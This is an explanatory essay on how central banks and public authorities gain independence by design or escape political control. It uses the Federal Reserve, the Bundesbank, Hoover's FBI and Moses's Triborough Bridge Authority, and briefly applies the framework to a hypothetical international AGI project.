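# Designed independence and escaped control in central banks and public authorities

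## What independence, accountability and loss of control mean

An independent public body is an organisation that uses state powers without taking day-to-day orders from elected politicians. Central banks, which issue a country's money and set its short-term interest rates, are the best-known kind. Many courts, market regulators and international organisations have similar independence. Political scientists call independent public bodies "non-majoritarian institutions". *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) lists their common features: lawmakers have given them formal authority over some field, voters do not elect them, and politicians can set their decisions aside only under strict conditions, if at all.

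A body can get into this position in two ways. In designed independence, lawmakers knowingly put it there for a stated task and keep the power to end the arrangement. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, is an example. In escaped control, the body gains a freedom from political direction that lawmakers never intended, or keeps one after they wanted it ended. The usual American example is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) under J. Edgar Hoover, its director for nearly half a century. The two conditions can look much the same from outside for a long time, because in both the head of the body can refuse a president something without consequence.

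### Delegation, agents and trustees

Designed independence and escaped control both begin with delegation, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees*, uses a standard definition of delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the principal can revoke. These conditions matter more than the grant, because a legislature that hands over a power with no limit and no way of getting it back has given it away rather than delegated it.

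A principal controls an agent through its power to change the terms, which includes dismissing the agent, cutting its budget or narrowing its job. Agents still drift from what the principal wants. Principal–agent theory, the branch of social science that studies this, traces the drift to a few causes, which Alter places on a spectrum from control to autonomy. At the controlled end, the principal can easily see what the agent is doing and change the terms, and it appoints people for short periods with no job protection. At the autonomous end, the agent knows far more than the principal, the terms are hard to change, and the people in charge have long or lifelong tenure.

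Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist on whose work Alter builds, argued that principals delegate for two different reasons. Sometimes they only want to save effort, so they choose a faithful agent and control it closely. At other times they want people to believe their promises, so they give the agent autonomy. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise before an election, and because everybody knows this, an obedient central bank does nothing to reassure them. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government does better by binding itself in advance, so it appoints people who do not share its temptations and does not interfere with their work.

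Alter calls such people trustees. Principals choose a trustee for his or her personal or professional reputation, let the trustee decide by his or her own best judgement, and expect the decisions to serve a third party, the beneficiary. Unlike an agent, who takes orders, a trustee is guided only by the purpose for which the power was granted. Majone, in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, argues that this fiduciary principle (the duty of someone who looks after another's affairs) should be central to governing all such bodies.

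Alter, writing about international courts, argues that threats to replace judges or cut their powers have rather little effect on them, because a trustee may prefer the punishment to the loss of reputation. This probably applies to central bankers too, at least in part, and if so, the quality that makes a trustee worth having also makes a bad one hard to control. Alter also warns that when an overseer never punishes a body, the body may be obeying, or the overseer may have decided that a fight would do more harm than good. The record looks the same in both cases, so the fact that no president ever dismissed Hoover does not by itself show that he obeyed them.

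### Goals, instruments, and law against practice

In their 1994 conference paper *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, the economists Debelle and Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose one's own objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means to an objective that someone else has set. Most later writers use this distinction. In New Zealand, the government and the central bank's governor agreed on an inflation goal in a contract and the bank decided how to reach it, so the bank had instrument independence but not goal independence. A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither. The Federal Reserve had considerable freedom over goals as well as means because its mandate (the task and limits that a founding law sets for a body) was vague.

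Debelle and Fischer wanted politicians to set the goal and central bankers to choose the means. One argument for this is that a body that picks its own goal is hard to fault, since it can always claim that whatever result it got was its goal. They also found that, across 17 industrialised countries, inflation was lower where the law required the central bank to pursue stable money and where the bank controlled its own instruments. The rules on appointments showed no significant link to inflation. A reader could fairly doubt this evidence, because in the regression that includes all three measures, the standard error on the legal objective is about as large as the estimate itself.

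The same literature shows that law and practice can differ widely. Indices of central bank independence are mostly based on statutes. Among rich countries, a high score goes with low inflation, but Debelle and Fischer report that the link disappears when poorer countries are included. A cruder measure, how often the governor loses the job, works better there. Frequent turnover goes with higher inflation and slower growth, regardless of the bank's legal independence.

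Recent American events show the gap between law and practice in a country with strong courts. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court ruled for her by five votes to four in June 2026. AP's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) explains that the justices upheld the rule that a president needs cause to remove a governor, and on the same day ended such protection for the heads of other agencies. This left the Federal Reserve with a legal standing that no other agency in Washington has. By October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, Trump had set up a committee to investigate the same allegations, saying that it was his job to fire subordinates who could not be trusted to tell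 the truth. Cook's lawyer, in a letter described in CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, called the process a façade for a decision already made. The Federal Reserve has so far continued to act independently, raising interest rates in September although Trump wanted them cut. But Cook has spent more than a year defending her job, and her position is less secure than the statute alone would suggest.

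### What counts as accountability

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, including openness, fairness and efficiency. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, cuts it down to a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a particular person or institution that sits in judgement, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The relationship has three parts:

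1. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it.
2. The forum can ask questions and challenge the answers.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He does not insist on formal penalties. Unwritten custom may require a minister to resign, a forum may veto a decision, and an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still get a wrong put right.

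Under Bovens's definition, an accountable public body must inform a named overseer, explain its decisions to that overseer, and face consequences if the overseer is not satisfied. This excludes transparency and consultation, which are often treated as accountability. A body can publish all its documents without any particular forum examining them, and consultation gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability in this sense concerns decisions already made.

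An authority can be both independent and accountable because independence concerns who may give it instructions before a decision, while accountability concerns who may demand an explanation afterwards. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, holds that the central bank should answer to the legislature for how well it has done its job, and that legislators should answer to voters for designing the arrangement and keeping it going. He thinks neither form of accountability works unless legislators understand what they have delegated, because otherwise they cannot ask the bank pertinent questions or tell voters what they gave away.

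### Four bodies on two scales

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Its governors serve 14-year terms that end in different years, so that no single government fills all the seats at once. It sets American interest rates without needing the president's approval.

The Deutsche Bundesbank, founded in 1957, was the central bank of West Germany and then of reunified Germany. It set German interest rates until 1999, when the European Central Bank took over. Because of its record on inflation, advocates of central bank independence around the world cited it as their main example.

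New York's legislature set up the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to build and run one toll crossing between Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx. Robert Moses, who never won an election, ran it from the mid-1930s until 1968. He used its toll income to build bridges, tunnels and roads across the region, often over the objections of mayors.

The FBI began in 1908 as a small investigative office in the Department of Justice. J. Edgar Hoover directed it from 1924 until he died in 1972. Under him, agents ran secret campaigns against civil-rights leaders and political groups. Congress did not fully investigate these campaigns until 1975.

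| Body | Independence in law | Independence in practice | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | High | High, under attack since 2025 | Substantial: answers to Congress |
| Bundesbank, 1957–1998 | High | High | Low: no duty to account to parliament |
| Triborough under Moses | Partial: a separate corporation with its own income | High | Low |
| FBI under Hoover | None: a bureau of the Justice Department | High | Full on paper, low in practice |

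The judgements about the two central banks' relations with their legislatures come from Debelle and Fischer. The rows for Triborough and the FBI are rougher because no comparable index covers them. The two central banks had about the same freedom to set interest rates, but only one had to explain itself to a legislature. A body can therefore gain accountability without losing independence. Debelle and Fischer note that the Bundesbank could be called accountable to public opinion, but this is weak accountability by Bovens's definition, because the public cannot summon anyone to answer questions.

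They thought this affected results. They estimated that in the disinflation of the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6 per cent of GDP for each percentage point fall in inflation, against 1.8 per cent in the United States. They argued that a bank nobody can question will tend to care too much about inflation and too little about recessions. The evidence is mixed, since two central banks are a small sample and the same research found no sign of such a trade-off across many countries.

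In the table, the Bundesbank has the same low mark for accountability as Triborough and the FBI, but few people would say that it had escaped control. Distinguishing it from the other two therefore requires another test.

### A test in three questions

- Did lawmakers grant the insulation knowingly?
- Does it cover only the task they granted?
- Can they take it back?

The questions about scope and recall follow from the definition of delegation, and the one about knowledge comes from the theory of legitimate government. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's criteria for insulating an agency from his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. Under these criteria, lawmakers may insulate an agency only after wide public debate, and they must state its purpose, its powers and the boundaries of those powers. On the question of recall, Tucker says that an independent central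 bank exists "at the assembly's pleasure".

The Bundesbank passes because a statute openly granted its independence and tied it to the currency, and parliament could have amended that statute, at least until the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 moved the matter to the European level. The bank was weakly accountable for its stewardship, but German legislators remained answerable for the arrangement. The Federal Reserve passes on knowledge and recall, since Congress granted its independence and can change that grant. It does less well on scope because its goals are loose. Money and Banking judges that the threats to the Federal Reserve's legitimacy grew sharply after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when it lent to troubled firms and relied on unconventional tools.

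Triborough fails most clearly on scope, because lawmakers approved an authority to build a bridge and it became a regional builder. It nearly fails on recall too, because its bond covenants (promises to lenders written into its bond contracts) limited what the state could later change. The FBI already fails on the first question, because no law ever granted Hoover independence. His superiors could have dismissed him at any time in his 48 years as director, but none did.

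Hoover's case shows the need to ask whether recall is possible in practice as well as in law. Thatcher and colleagues studied what happens when politicians turn against independent bodies in Europe, Africa and Latin America. They use "de-delegation" to mean formally cutting a body's powers, tightening the controls on it or abolishing it. They found little widespread or lasting de-delegation, and politicians often widened the powers of the same bodies. Governments that did push back tended to use existing controls or ignore decisions. The United States, for instance, blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization. These findings can be read as good news, since designed independence seems to survive political hostility, but they also mean that a legal right of recall is weak evidence that politicians could use it if they never have.

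### Why the question arises for a joint AI project

A joint AI project would be a single organisation, owned or overseen by several governments, that develops the most capable AI systems. No such project exists. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which its publishers describe as work in progress, sketches one possible model. The project would copy Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would lead the project and run it from day to day, and other member countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

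Such a project would be near the autonomous end of Alter's line from the start. Its staff would have rare expertise, so the governments overseeing it would struggle to judge its work. Forethought expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to have mainly commercial uses, so the project could have its own income, and a cut in its public budget might then have little effect. It could also have a technical monopoly. Forethought notes that proposals for international projects generally require all development of the most advanced AI to happen inside the project, which would leave dissatisfied governments with no other developer to hire.

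Recall is even harder when an institution has several principals. Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's law by itself. Tucker's rule is that an assembly can rescind or recast a central bank's mandate, but he makes an exception for the European Central Bank, whose mandate rests on a treaty among many states. Similarly, Alter reports that some scholars think the European Court of Justice has fairly wide discretion because changing European rules requires every member's agreement. A project to build artificial general intelligence would probably have the same problem if it were founded by treaty, with higher stakes. Forethought thinks the first such project could become a de facto world government without anybody having decided that it should, if AI progress then sped up enough. It recommends that a coalition of democratic governments run any such project under explicitly interim arrangements.

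## Why lawmakers give up control on purpose

Legislatures rarely give power to people they cannot easily dismiss. When they do so deliberately, economists usually explain it by the commitment problem. Kydland and Prescott gave the problem its modern form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), work that earned them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose everyone would be better off if nobody built there, and the government announces that it will not pay for dams to protect anyone who does. People know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government does the sensible thing at each step and still gets the result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the flood plain would prevent this.

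Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if governments always did this, there would soon be few new inventions. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance and stick to it.

The policymakers in Kydland and Prescott's model know how the economy works, want what the public wants and take the whole future into account. A problem still arises because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and once they have acted, the government has no reason to do what they expected. Electing less selfish or more far-sighted politicians would therefore not solve it.

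### Inflation as a worked case

Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, and lenders and borrowers agree on interest. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. The government also gains, because its debts shrink in real value. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, point out that the United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. The Federal Reserve brought in roughly as much in a year by creating money.

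Their model is small enough to work by hand. In a simple version, the government's loss in any year is:

loss = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the value of one percentage point of surprise inflation. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the gain from surprise inflation. In this example, b is 4.

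People form their expectations before the government chooses inflation. By then it cannot change what they expect, so it only weighs the harm from a little more inflation against the benefit. When inflation is π, a small increase does harm of π per percentage point and brings a benefit of 4, so the government gains by raising inflation until it reaches 4 per cent. But everyone else can do this calculation too, so they expect 4 per cent, and wages and interest rates already allow for it. The government ends up with 4 per cent inflation, a loss of 8, and no more output or jobs than it would have had with stable prices.

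| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero and the government breaks it | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| A rule binds the government to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government is free to choose and nobody is fooled | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A banker who weighs surprises at 1 decides | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

People don't believe a promise of zero inflation because, if they did, the government would gain from breaking it.

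In Barro and Gordon's model, concern for its reputation can hold a government to a promise of low inflation, but not to a promise of zero. They suppose that after a broken promise people expect 4 per cent inflation for one year and then trust the government again. A government that breaks a promise of zero gains 8 this year and loses 8 next year. Because governments give next year's losses somewhat less weight than this year's gains, the loss is too small to deter cheating. If q is the weight the government puts on next year's loss, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q). This is about 0.2 per cent when q is 0.9 and 1.3 per cent when q is 0.5. A minister who expects to be out of office next year might have a q well below 0.5. These numbers depend on the assumption that distrust lasts one year, and Barro and Gordon say that other lengths are possible.

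In the last row of the table, the government instead hands the decision to a central banker who values a surprise at 1 rather than 4. The banker chooses 1 per cent inflation, people expect 1 per cent, and the loss by the public's measure falls from 8 to 0.5. Output is the same as before, so in this model the public gives up nothing by appointing someone who cares less about jobs than it does.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, concluded that the ideal central banker puts more weight on inflation than the public does, but not unlimited weight, because economies suffer shocks. When the price of oil jumps, for example, prices rise and output falls at the same time. Most people would accept some extra inflation for a while to save jobs, but a banker who cares only about inflation will raise interest rates and deepen the recession. Employment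 then swings more than the public would like, especially when the shocks are large.

A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, offers a way to avoid this drawback. It gives a central banker who shares the public's preferences an inflation target below the rate the public wants. In the paper's example, the target would be minus 4 per cent, and the banker's temptation to add 4 points would bring inflation to zero. In the simplest version of the model, this works as well as a binding rule and causes no extra swings in employment. However, a governor would probably struggle to convince parliament that missing the target by 4 points every year is a success.

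A central bank may also know things about the economy that the public cannot check. It needs some freedom to act on that knowledge, but it can then break a promise and claim that special circumstances required it. In theory, the best answer is a legal cap on inflation that leaves the bank free to choose any rate below it. The stronger the temptation to inflate and the less important the private information, the less freedom the law should leave, and in the extreme case none.

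### What keeps the banker to the promise

Appointing a strict banker only helps if the government then leaves the banker alone. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties string round it and puts it on a high shelf, but each time Toad points out that they can still get at them. A central bank law has the same limit. Parliament can always repeal it, so the law can at most make repeal slow and public.

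The banker also needs a reason to keep the promise. Tucker complains that the literature inspired by Kydland and Prescott assumes that somebody will stick to the rule. His own answer, which builds on work by the economists Alesina and Tabellini, is that elected politicians need to be popular now, whereas officials want the respect of colleagues and the public, which they can earn by doing the job that the law describes. This works only if outsiders can tell whether the officials did the job. It also fails if officials care more about their next job, or if nobody in the country gives credit for this sort of service.

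In the Macro Musings podcast interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker describes what happens when people don't trust a central bank to keep inflation low. A central banker promises 2 per cent inflation in a country that has had 10 per cent for years. Employers and unions have heard this before, so they agree on wages that assume 10 per cent. The banker can now reach 2 per cent only by causing a terrible recession, and gives in. The banker may have meant the promise, but it failed because nobody believed it.

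Politicians have other motives for giving up control. In the same interview, Tucker asks why a Labour government made the Bank of England independent in 1997, when people usually expect the right to favour tight money. He argues that a right-wing party may prefer to keep interest rates in political hands because it expects the left to mismanage them and lose the next election, so the left has the most to gain from giving the power away. He also recalls that Margaret Thatcher and John Major opposed independence for the Bank of England but were prepared to tie the pound to the Deutsche Mark, which made British interest rates depend on Germany's independent central bank.

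Tucker also makes a constitutional argument. Parliaments fought for centuries to make rulers ask their permission before raising taxes. A president or prime minister who controlled the printing of money could fund spending without that permission and shrink the public debt through inflation. On this view, the legislature gives the power to an independent body partly to keep it from the executive, and so protects its own control over taxation. This argument would hold even if the commitment problem disappeared, but it does not show that the central bank should also supervise commercial banks or choose which industries get cheap loans.

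### Does independence lower inflation?

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) studied sixteen rich countries. They averaged two earlier indices of independence, which other economists had built from central bank statutes, and compared the result with each country's economic record. The inflation data cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart of their data. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. But Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

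This is close to what the worked case predicts, since governments that kept control had higher inflation but no higher output. It fits less well with Rogoff's prediction that strict central bankers make employment less steady. But sixteen countries are too few to rule out a small effect of that kind, and the large economic losses that Debelle and Fischer measured when Germany lowered inflation suggest there may be one.

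Cukierman and colleagues coded the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, in four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored each law from 0 to 1 on sixteen features. On dismissal, for example, a law scores 0 if the executive can remove the governor unconditionally and 0.83 if it can do so only for reasons unrelated to policy. Half of the weight goes to limits on lending to the government, and only a fifth to the governor's appointment, term and dismissal. A high score can therefore reflect a ban on lending to the government more than freedom from its orders.

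"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) treats the legal score as a sign of how much independence legislators meant to give. It measures independence in practice by counting changes of governor and using a questionnaire sent to specialists on 23 countries. The results show the same split between rich and poor countries that Debelle and Fischer described. The link between turnover and inflation is hard to interpret, though, because high inflation may lead to a governor's removal.

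A statute alone can achieve little. Cukierman and colleagues found only two countries whose laws gave the central bank an unequivocal mandate for price stability. They were West Germany and the Philippines, and prices in the Philippines rose by about half in 1984.

The same gap between law and practice appeared in the United States under Richard Nixon. Tucker (Finance & Development, 2020) calls Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman at the time, the most famous case of a central banker who was secretly a politician's ally. In Tucker's account, Burns put Nixon's re-election in 1972 ahead of his legal duty. An index of laws would not have shown this, because no statute changed.

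The economist Thomas Drechsel used this episode to estimate the effects of political pressure. He collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Most contact is harmless, so he used what historians know about Nixon's dealings with Burns to separate pressure from ordinary conversation. He found that pressure raised prices strongly and for a long time without raising output. This is probably the most direct test of the theory, because it examines pressure itself instead of comparing countries that differ in many other ways. But it relies heavily on the dealings between one president and one chairman.

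The main objection to the comparisons between countries is that independence and low inflation may have a common cause. Adam Posen, an American economist, argued in the 1990s that in some countries powerful opponents of inflation, above all in the financial industry, both protect the central bank and keep inflation low. More broadly, a public that hates inflation will vote for politicians who avoid it and punish those who bully the central bank. If so, a country without such support could copy the German statute word for word and gain very little.

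The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists a similar criticism, that the studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation and missed the underlying one. It also criticises them for mixing years of fixed and floating exchange rates. A country that fixes its currency to another's largely imports that country's inflation, regardless of its own central bank law, and Alesina and Summers's data include many years of fixed rates.

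The results from developing countries fit Posen's argument well, but they also fit the simpler explanation that governments there often ignored the law. Drechsel's result is harder for Posen to explain, because American law and attitudes to inflation did not change each time a president pressured the Federal Reserve. It seems likely that protection from political pressure lowers inflation, but much less likely that a legislature can get this benefit just by passing a statute.

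Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, describes five decades of reform that generally made central banks more independent of the executive. Because nearly all countries moved in this direction during the same decades, it is difficult in newer comparisons to separate the effect of the reforms from that of other changes in the world economy.

Summers himself later had doubts. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Tucker (2018) quotes him as arguing in 2017 that the case for independence loses its force when inflation is too low. Tucker replied that the commitment problem also arises when inflation is low. He thinks elected politicians would have struggled after 2008 to keep interest rates low enough, because savers vote, and investors would have suspected them of planning to inflate away the debt. Inflation returned in 2021, so Summers'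 premise no longer holds, but his further point that monetary policy had become more political still stands.

### How much of the independence was designed

The commitment problem cannot explain why Congress founded the Federal Reserve, since the dollar's link to gold already limited inflation. Congress had let the charters of two earlier national banks expire, and it acted after a banking panic in 1907. The argument in 1913 was about who should control credit. Mercatus Center's *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*, a summary of a study by the legal historian Peter Conti-Brown, describes the outcome as a compromise between central and local authority and between public and private control. The new system had twelve regional Reserve Banks and a board in Washington that the Secretary of the Treasury chaired.

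In 1935 Congress removed the Treasury Secretary from the Federal Reserve's board and created the present structure. The president appoints seven governors with the Senate's consent, who sit with five of the twelve regional bank presidents on the committee that decides monetary policy. These changes made the Federal Reserve much more independent on paper, but in 1942 it agreed to hold down interest rates on government debt, with a ceiling of 2.5 per cent on long-term bonds, so that the Treasury could finance the war cheaply. The Treasury wanted to keep the arrangement after the war.

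The quarrel between the Treasury and the Federal Reserve peaked during the Korean War, when inflation surged. In January 1951 President Truman called the whole Federal Open Market Committee to the White House, and his staff then announced, wrongly, that it had promised to keep supporting the price of government bonds. Marriner Eccles, a former chairman who was still a governor, gave the newspapers the Federal Reserve's record of the meeting. In March the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced an "accord" that freed the central bank from the duty to hold interest rates down.

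Congress never voted on the accord. Some members, notably Senator Paul Douglas, had sided with the Federal Reserve, and in later decades Congress amended the Federal Reserve Act several times without changing the bank's independence. Lawmakers therefore knowingly accepted an independence that had partly developed without them. Conti-Brown argues that the institution has continued to move away from its original design. For example, the chair became far more powerful in the 1980s and 1990s, and 69 per cent of the regional bank presidents are former Federal Reserve employees, although Congress had meant them to represent their regions.

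In West Germany the order was reversed, and the central bank became independent before there was a federal government. The American and British military authorities founded the Bank deutscher Länder in March 1948, three months before the Deutsche Mark replaced the old currency. They gave it a federal structure like the Federal Reserve's. German politicians could not give it orders, although an Allied commission could until 1951. The 1949 constitution required the new federal state to establish a central bank but did not require that the bank be independent.

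German lawmakers chose to keep their central bank independent despite the chancellor's objections to its policy. In 1956 Chancellor Adenauer attacked the bank's interest rate increases in a speech to industrialists in Cologne. The following year parliament passed the Bundesbank Act, which gave the new bank the task of safeguarding the currency and freed it from government instructions. The Act also required the bank to support the government's general economic policy as far as that task allowed. Foreign occupiers had drawn up the original design, but by 1957 the Germans had watched it work for nine years and knew that an independent bank could act against a chancellor's wishes.

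### Tucker's conditions for giving power away

Neither history supplies a general rule about which powers a legislature should give away. Tucker proposes one in his Principles for Delegation. He begins with expertise, probably the most popular reason for making agencies independent, and argues that it is "necessary but not sufficient" because experts can advise and leave the decision to a politician. In Britain, for about five years before 1997, the Bank of England published its advice on interest rates and ministers decided.

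A commitment problem is not enough to explain why lawmakers give up control, because governments face one almost everywhere. Barro and Gordon compare surprise inflation to a tax on capital, which doesn't discourage saving and investment if it is unexpected. By the logic of their model, tax policy should also go to an independent body. Yet Money and Banking opens with the economist Alan Blinder's observation that democracies with independent central banks leave taxes to elected officials. Tucker's explanation is that taxes determine who gets what, and voters should be able to remove the people who decide that.

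Besides wide public debate, he therefore sets seven conditions:

1. **Lawmakers can specify the goal.** British ministers set the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 per cent, and anyone can compare it with the published figures. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has to protect investors and also help companies raise capital, and no law fixes the balance between them.
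2. **The public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.** Almost nobody wants high and variable inflation. American climate policy fails here, in Tucker's view, because the public has not settled what it wants, even if the experts have.
3. **There is a commitment problem.**
4. **The tools are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency.** If only two people understood a subject and one of them had the job, the public debate would consist of the other one shouting from outside.
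5. **The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift the balance of political power.** Side effects are tolerable. When central banks bought bonds after 2008, asset prices rose and the rich probably gained, but that was not what the banks were choosing. Deciding whether to support house prices in Alabama or Manhattan would be a different matter.
6. **The legislature is able to oversee the agency.** Tucker thinks the committees that question the Federal Reserve in the House and the European Central Bank in the European Parliament are far too large. With seventy members taking a few minutes each, a central banker has an easy day.
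7. **Society can reward the officials with esteem.** Otherwise they have little reason to care about the goal.

Tucker spent 33 years at a central bank, and central banks unsurprisingly do well on his conditions. The second is also open to abuse, since anyone who wants an agency to be independent will claim that the public agrees about its purpose. But Tucker does use the conditions to criticize existing agencies, citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the financial crisis, as a case of too much delegation. Money and Banking adds that consumer protection is intensely political and that it is unclear how a legislature should judge the bureau's performance. Even the Federal Reserve gets only "a half-pass" on the first condition, because it chose its own 2 per cent target in 2012.

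Once a legislature has decided to delegate, Tucker's design precepts cover how to do it. The most important are these:

- The law sets an objective that outsiders can monitor. If there are several objectives, it ranks them.
- A committee decides by one person, one vote. Its members have long, staggered terms, and no single politician can appoint them all.
- The agency controls its own instruments and does not depend on frequent political approval of its budget. If politicians can override it, the law says so openly, and they must tell the legislature and the public when they do.
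- The agency publishes the principles by which it will use its discretion, and enough data for others to check its results.
- The law settles in advance what happens when a disaster takes the agency to the edge of its powers. Only elected politicians may extend them.

Tucker also argues that an agency should have more than one mission only if the missions belong together and each meets the seven conditions. Each mission should then have its own committee, and most members of each committee should serve on no other. He admits that the Bank of England falls short of his standards, because no formal committee decides when it lends to troubled banks.

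He helped design the powers the bank received after the financial crisis, and says he and his colleagues turned down some that the government offered and asked for tighter limits on others. They felt that a democracy should limit the power of an unelected body. They also calculated that, where parliament can change the law easily, a central bank with too much power would eventually have less than it started with.

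## How public authorities escaped political control

Unlike Tucker and his colleagues, who asked for tighter limits on their own powers, Robert Moses spent more than thirty years removing the limits on his. He did much of this through laws that New York's legislature passed openly. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) made the story famous. Historians still dispute Caro's verdict on Moses but largely agree on how the Triborough Bridge Authority grew.

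### An authority for one bridge

A public authority, in the American sense, is a corporation that a state sets up to build something, borrow the money for it and repay the lenders from tolls or fees. The historian Owen Gutfreund, in an essay in Ballon and Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), writes that Moses copied the form from the Port of New York Authority, which ran bridges and tunnels between New York and New Jersey.

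New York City started work on the Triborough Bridge in 1929 and ran out of money in the Depression. In 1933 the state legislature created the Triborough Bridge Authority to finish it, and the federal government put up about $44 million in loans and grants. The bridge opened in July 1936, at a cost of about $60 million. Such an authority was supposed to collect tolls until it had repaid its bonds and then cease to exist.

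Gutfreund explains that elected officials liked this arrangement because it gave them large public works in the middle of the Depression with little or no money from the budget, and the tolls paid for maintenance too. Voters did not have to approve the bonds, and the debt did not count towards the legal limits on city and state borrowing. But budget votes, referendums and debt limits are also the usual opportunities to refuse a project. Legislators intended some of Triborough's freedom, since they chose to keep a toll bridge out of the budget. They are much less likely to have meant to create a body that would decide where the region's roads went.

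Moses joined the authority's board in 1934 and soon ran it. He was unusually good at drafting laws. In 1924 he had written the statutes for two state park posts that he then took. The statutes gave him no power over highways, which state and federal engineers controlled, but he had included the power to build roads inside parks. He laid out long, thin parks across Long Island and built roads down the middle of them.

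He used the same skill on Triborough. In the later 1930s the legislature amended the authority's law at his request, and according to Caro, few legislators understood the new clauses. The important one concerned refinancing. The present text, which the New York State Senate publishes, lets the authority replace its bonds with new ones whether or not the old ones are due, and borrow "partly for any other corporate purpose" at the same time. An authority with this power never has to finish repaying its debts. Reason's *The Power Broker*, a review of Caro's book, calls it a "gimmick" for making authority bonds perpetual.

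Moses had a personal reason to keep Triborough building. He dreaded becoming a caretaker who would "collect nickels and dimes for the rest of my life", according to a passage from Caro that Friedman quotes in an essay for the magazine *The Hypocrite Reader*. Caro points out that an authority that only collected tolls would pay off its bonds and have to close, so it could survive only by taking on new projects. This gave Triborough a reason to keep building whether or not the region needed another bridge.

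### The promise to bondholders

Triborough's law also includes a pledge to the authority's bondholders, which Counsel Stack's *Agreement of the state* reproduces. New York promises not to "limit or alter" the authority's rights to run its crossings and set sufficient tolls until the bondholders are repaid in full with interest.

The state also promises to protect the authority from competition. It will allow no competing road crossing of the East River above 73rd Street in Manhattan, to protect the northern bridges, and none below the Queensboro Bridge, near 60th Street, to protect the tunnels further south. The state could therefore build a competing road bridge only along the dozen or so blocks in between. Railway crossings are exempt.

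Lenders had a good reason to ask for such promises. Before a bridge exists, the state wants their money and will agree to high tolls. Once the bridge opens, a governor can win votes by cutting the tolls. This is the commitment problem again. Without a binding promise, lenders would have charged higher interest or refused to lend.

The United States Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so a promise to bondholders is much harder to undo than an ordinary statute. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised the Port Authority's bondholders that they would limit the authority's spending on loss-making passenger railways, but in 1974 they repealed the promise. According to the court opinion in *United States Trust Company v. State*, published by Justia, New Jersey's governor signed the repeal on 30 April 1974 and a bank holding the bonds sued the same day. The Supreme Court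 ruled for the bondholders in 1977.

The promise to lenders lasts as long as the authority has unpaid bonds, and the power to refinance means it can always sell more, so together they have no natural end. Either one alone would have done little harm. The promise would have lapsed if Triborough had been obliged to close after repaying its first bonds, and without the promise the legislature could have taken back the power to refinance whenever it liked.

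### Tolls, plans and jobs

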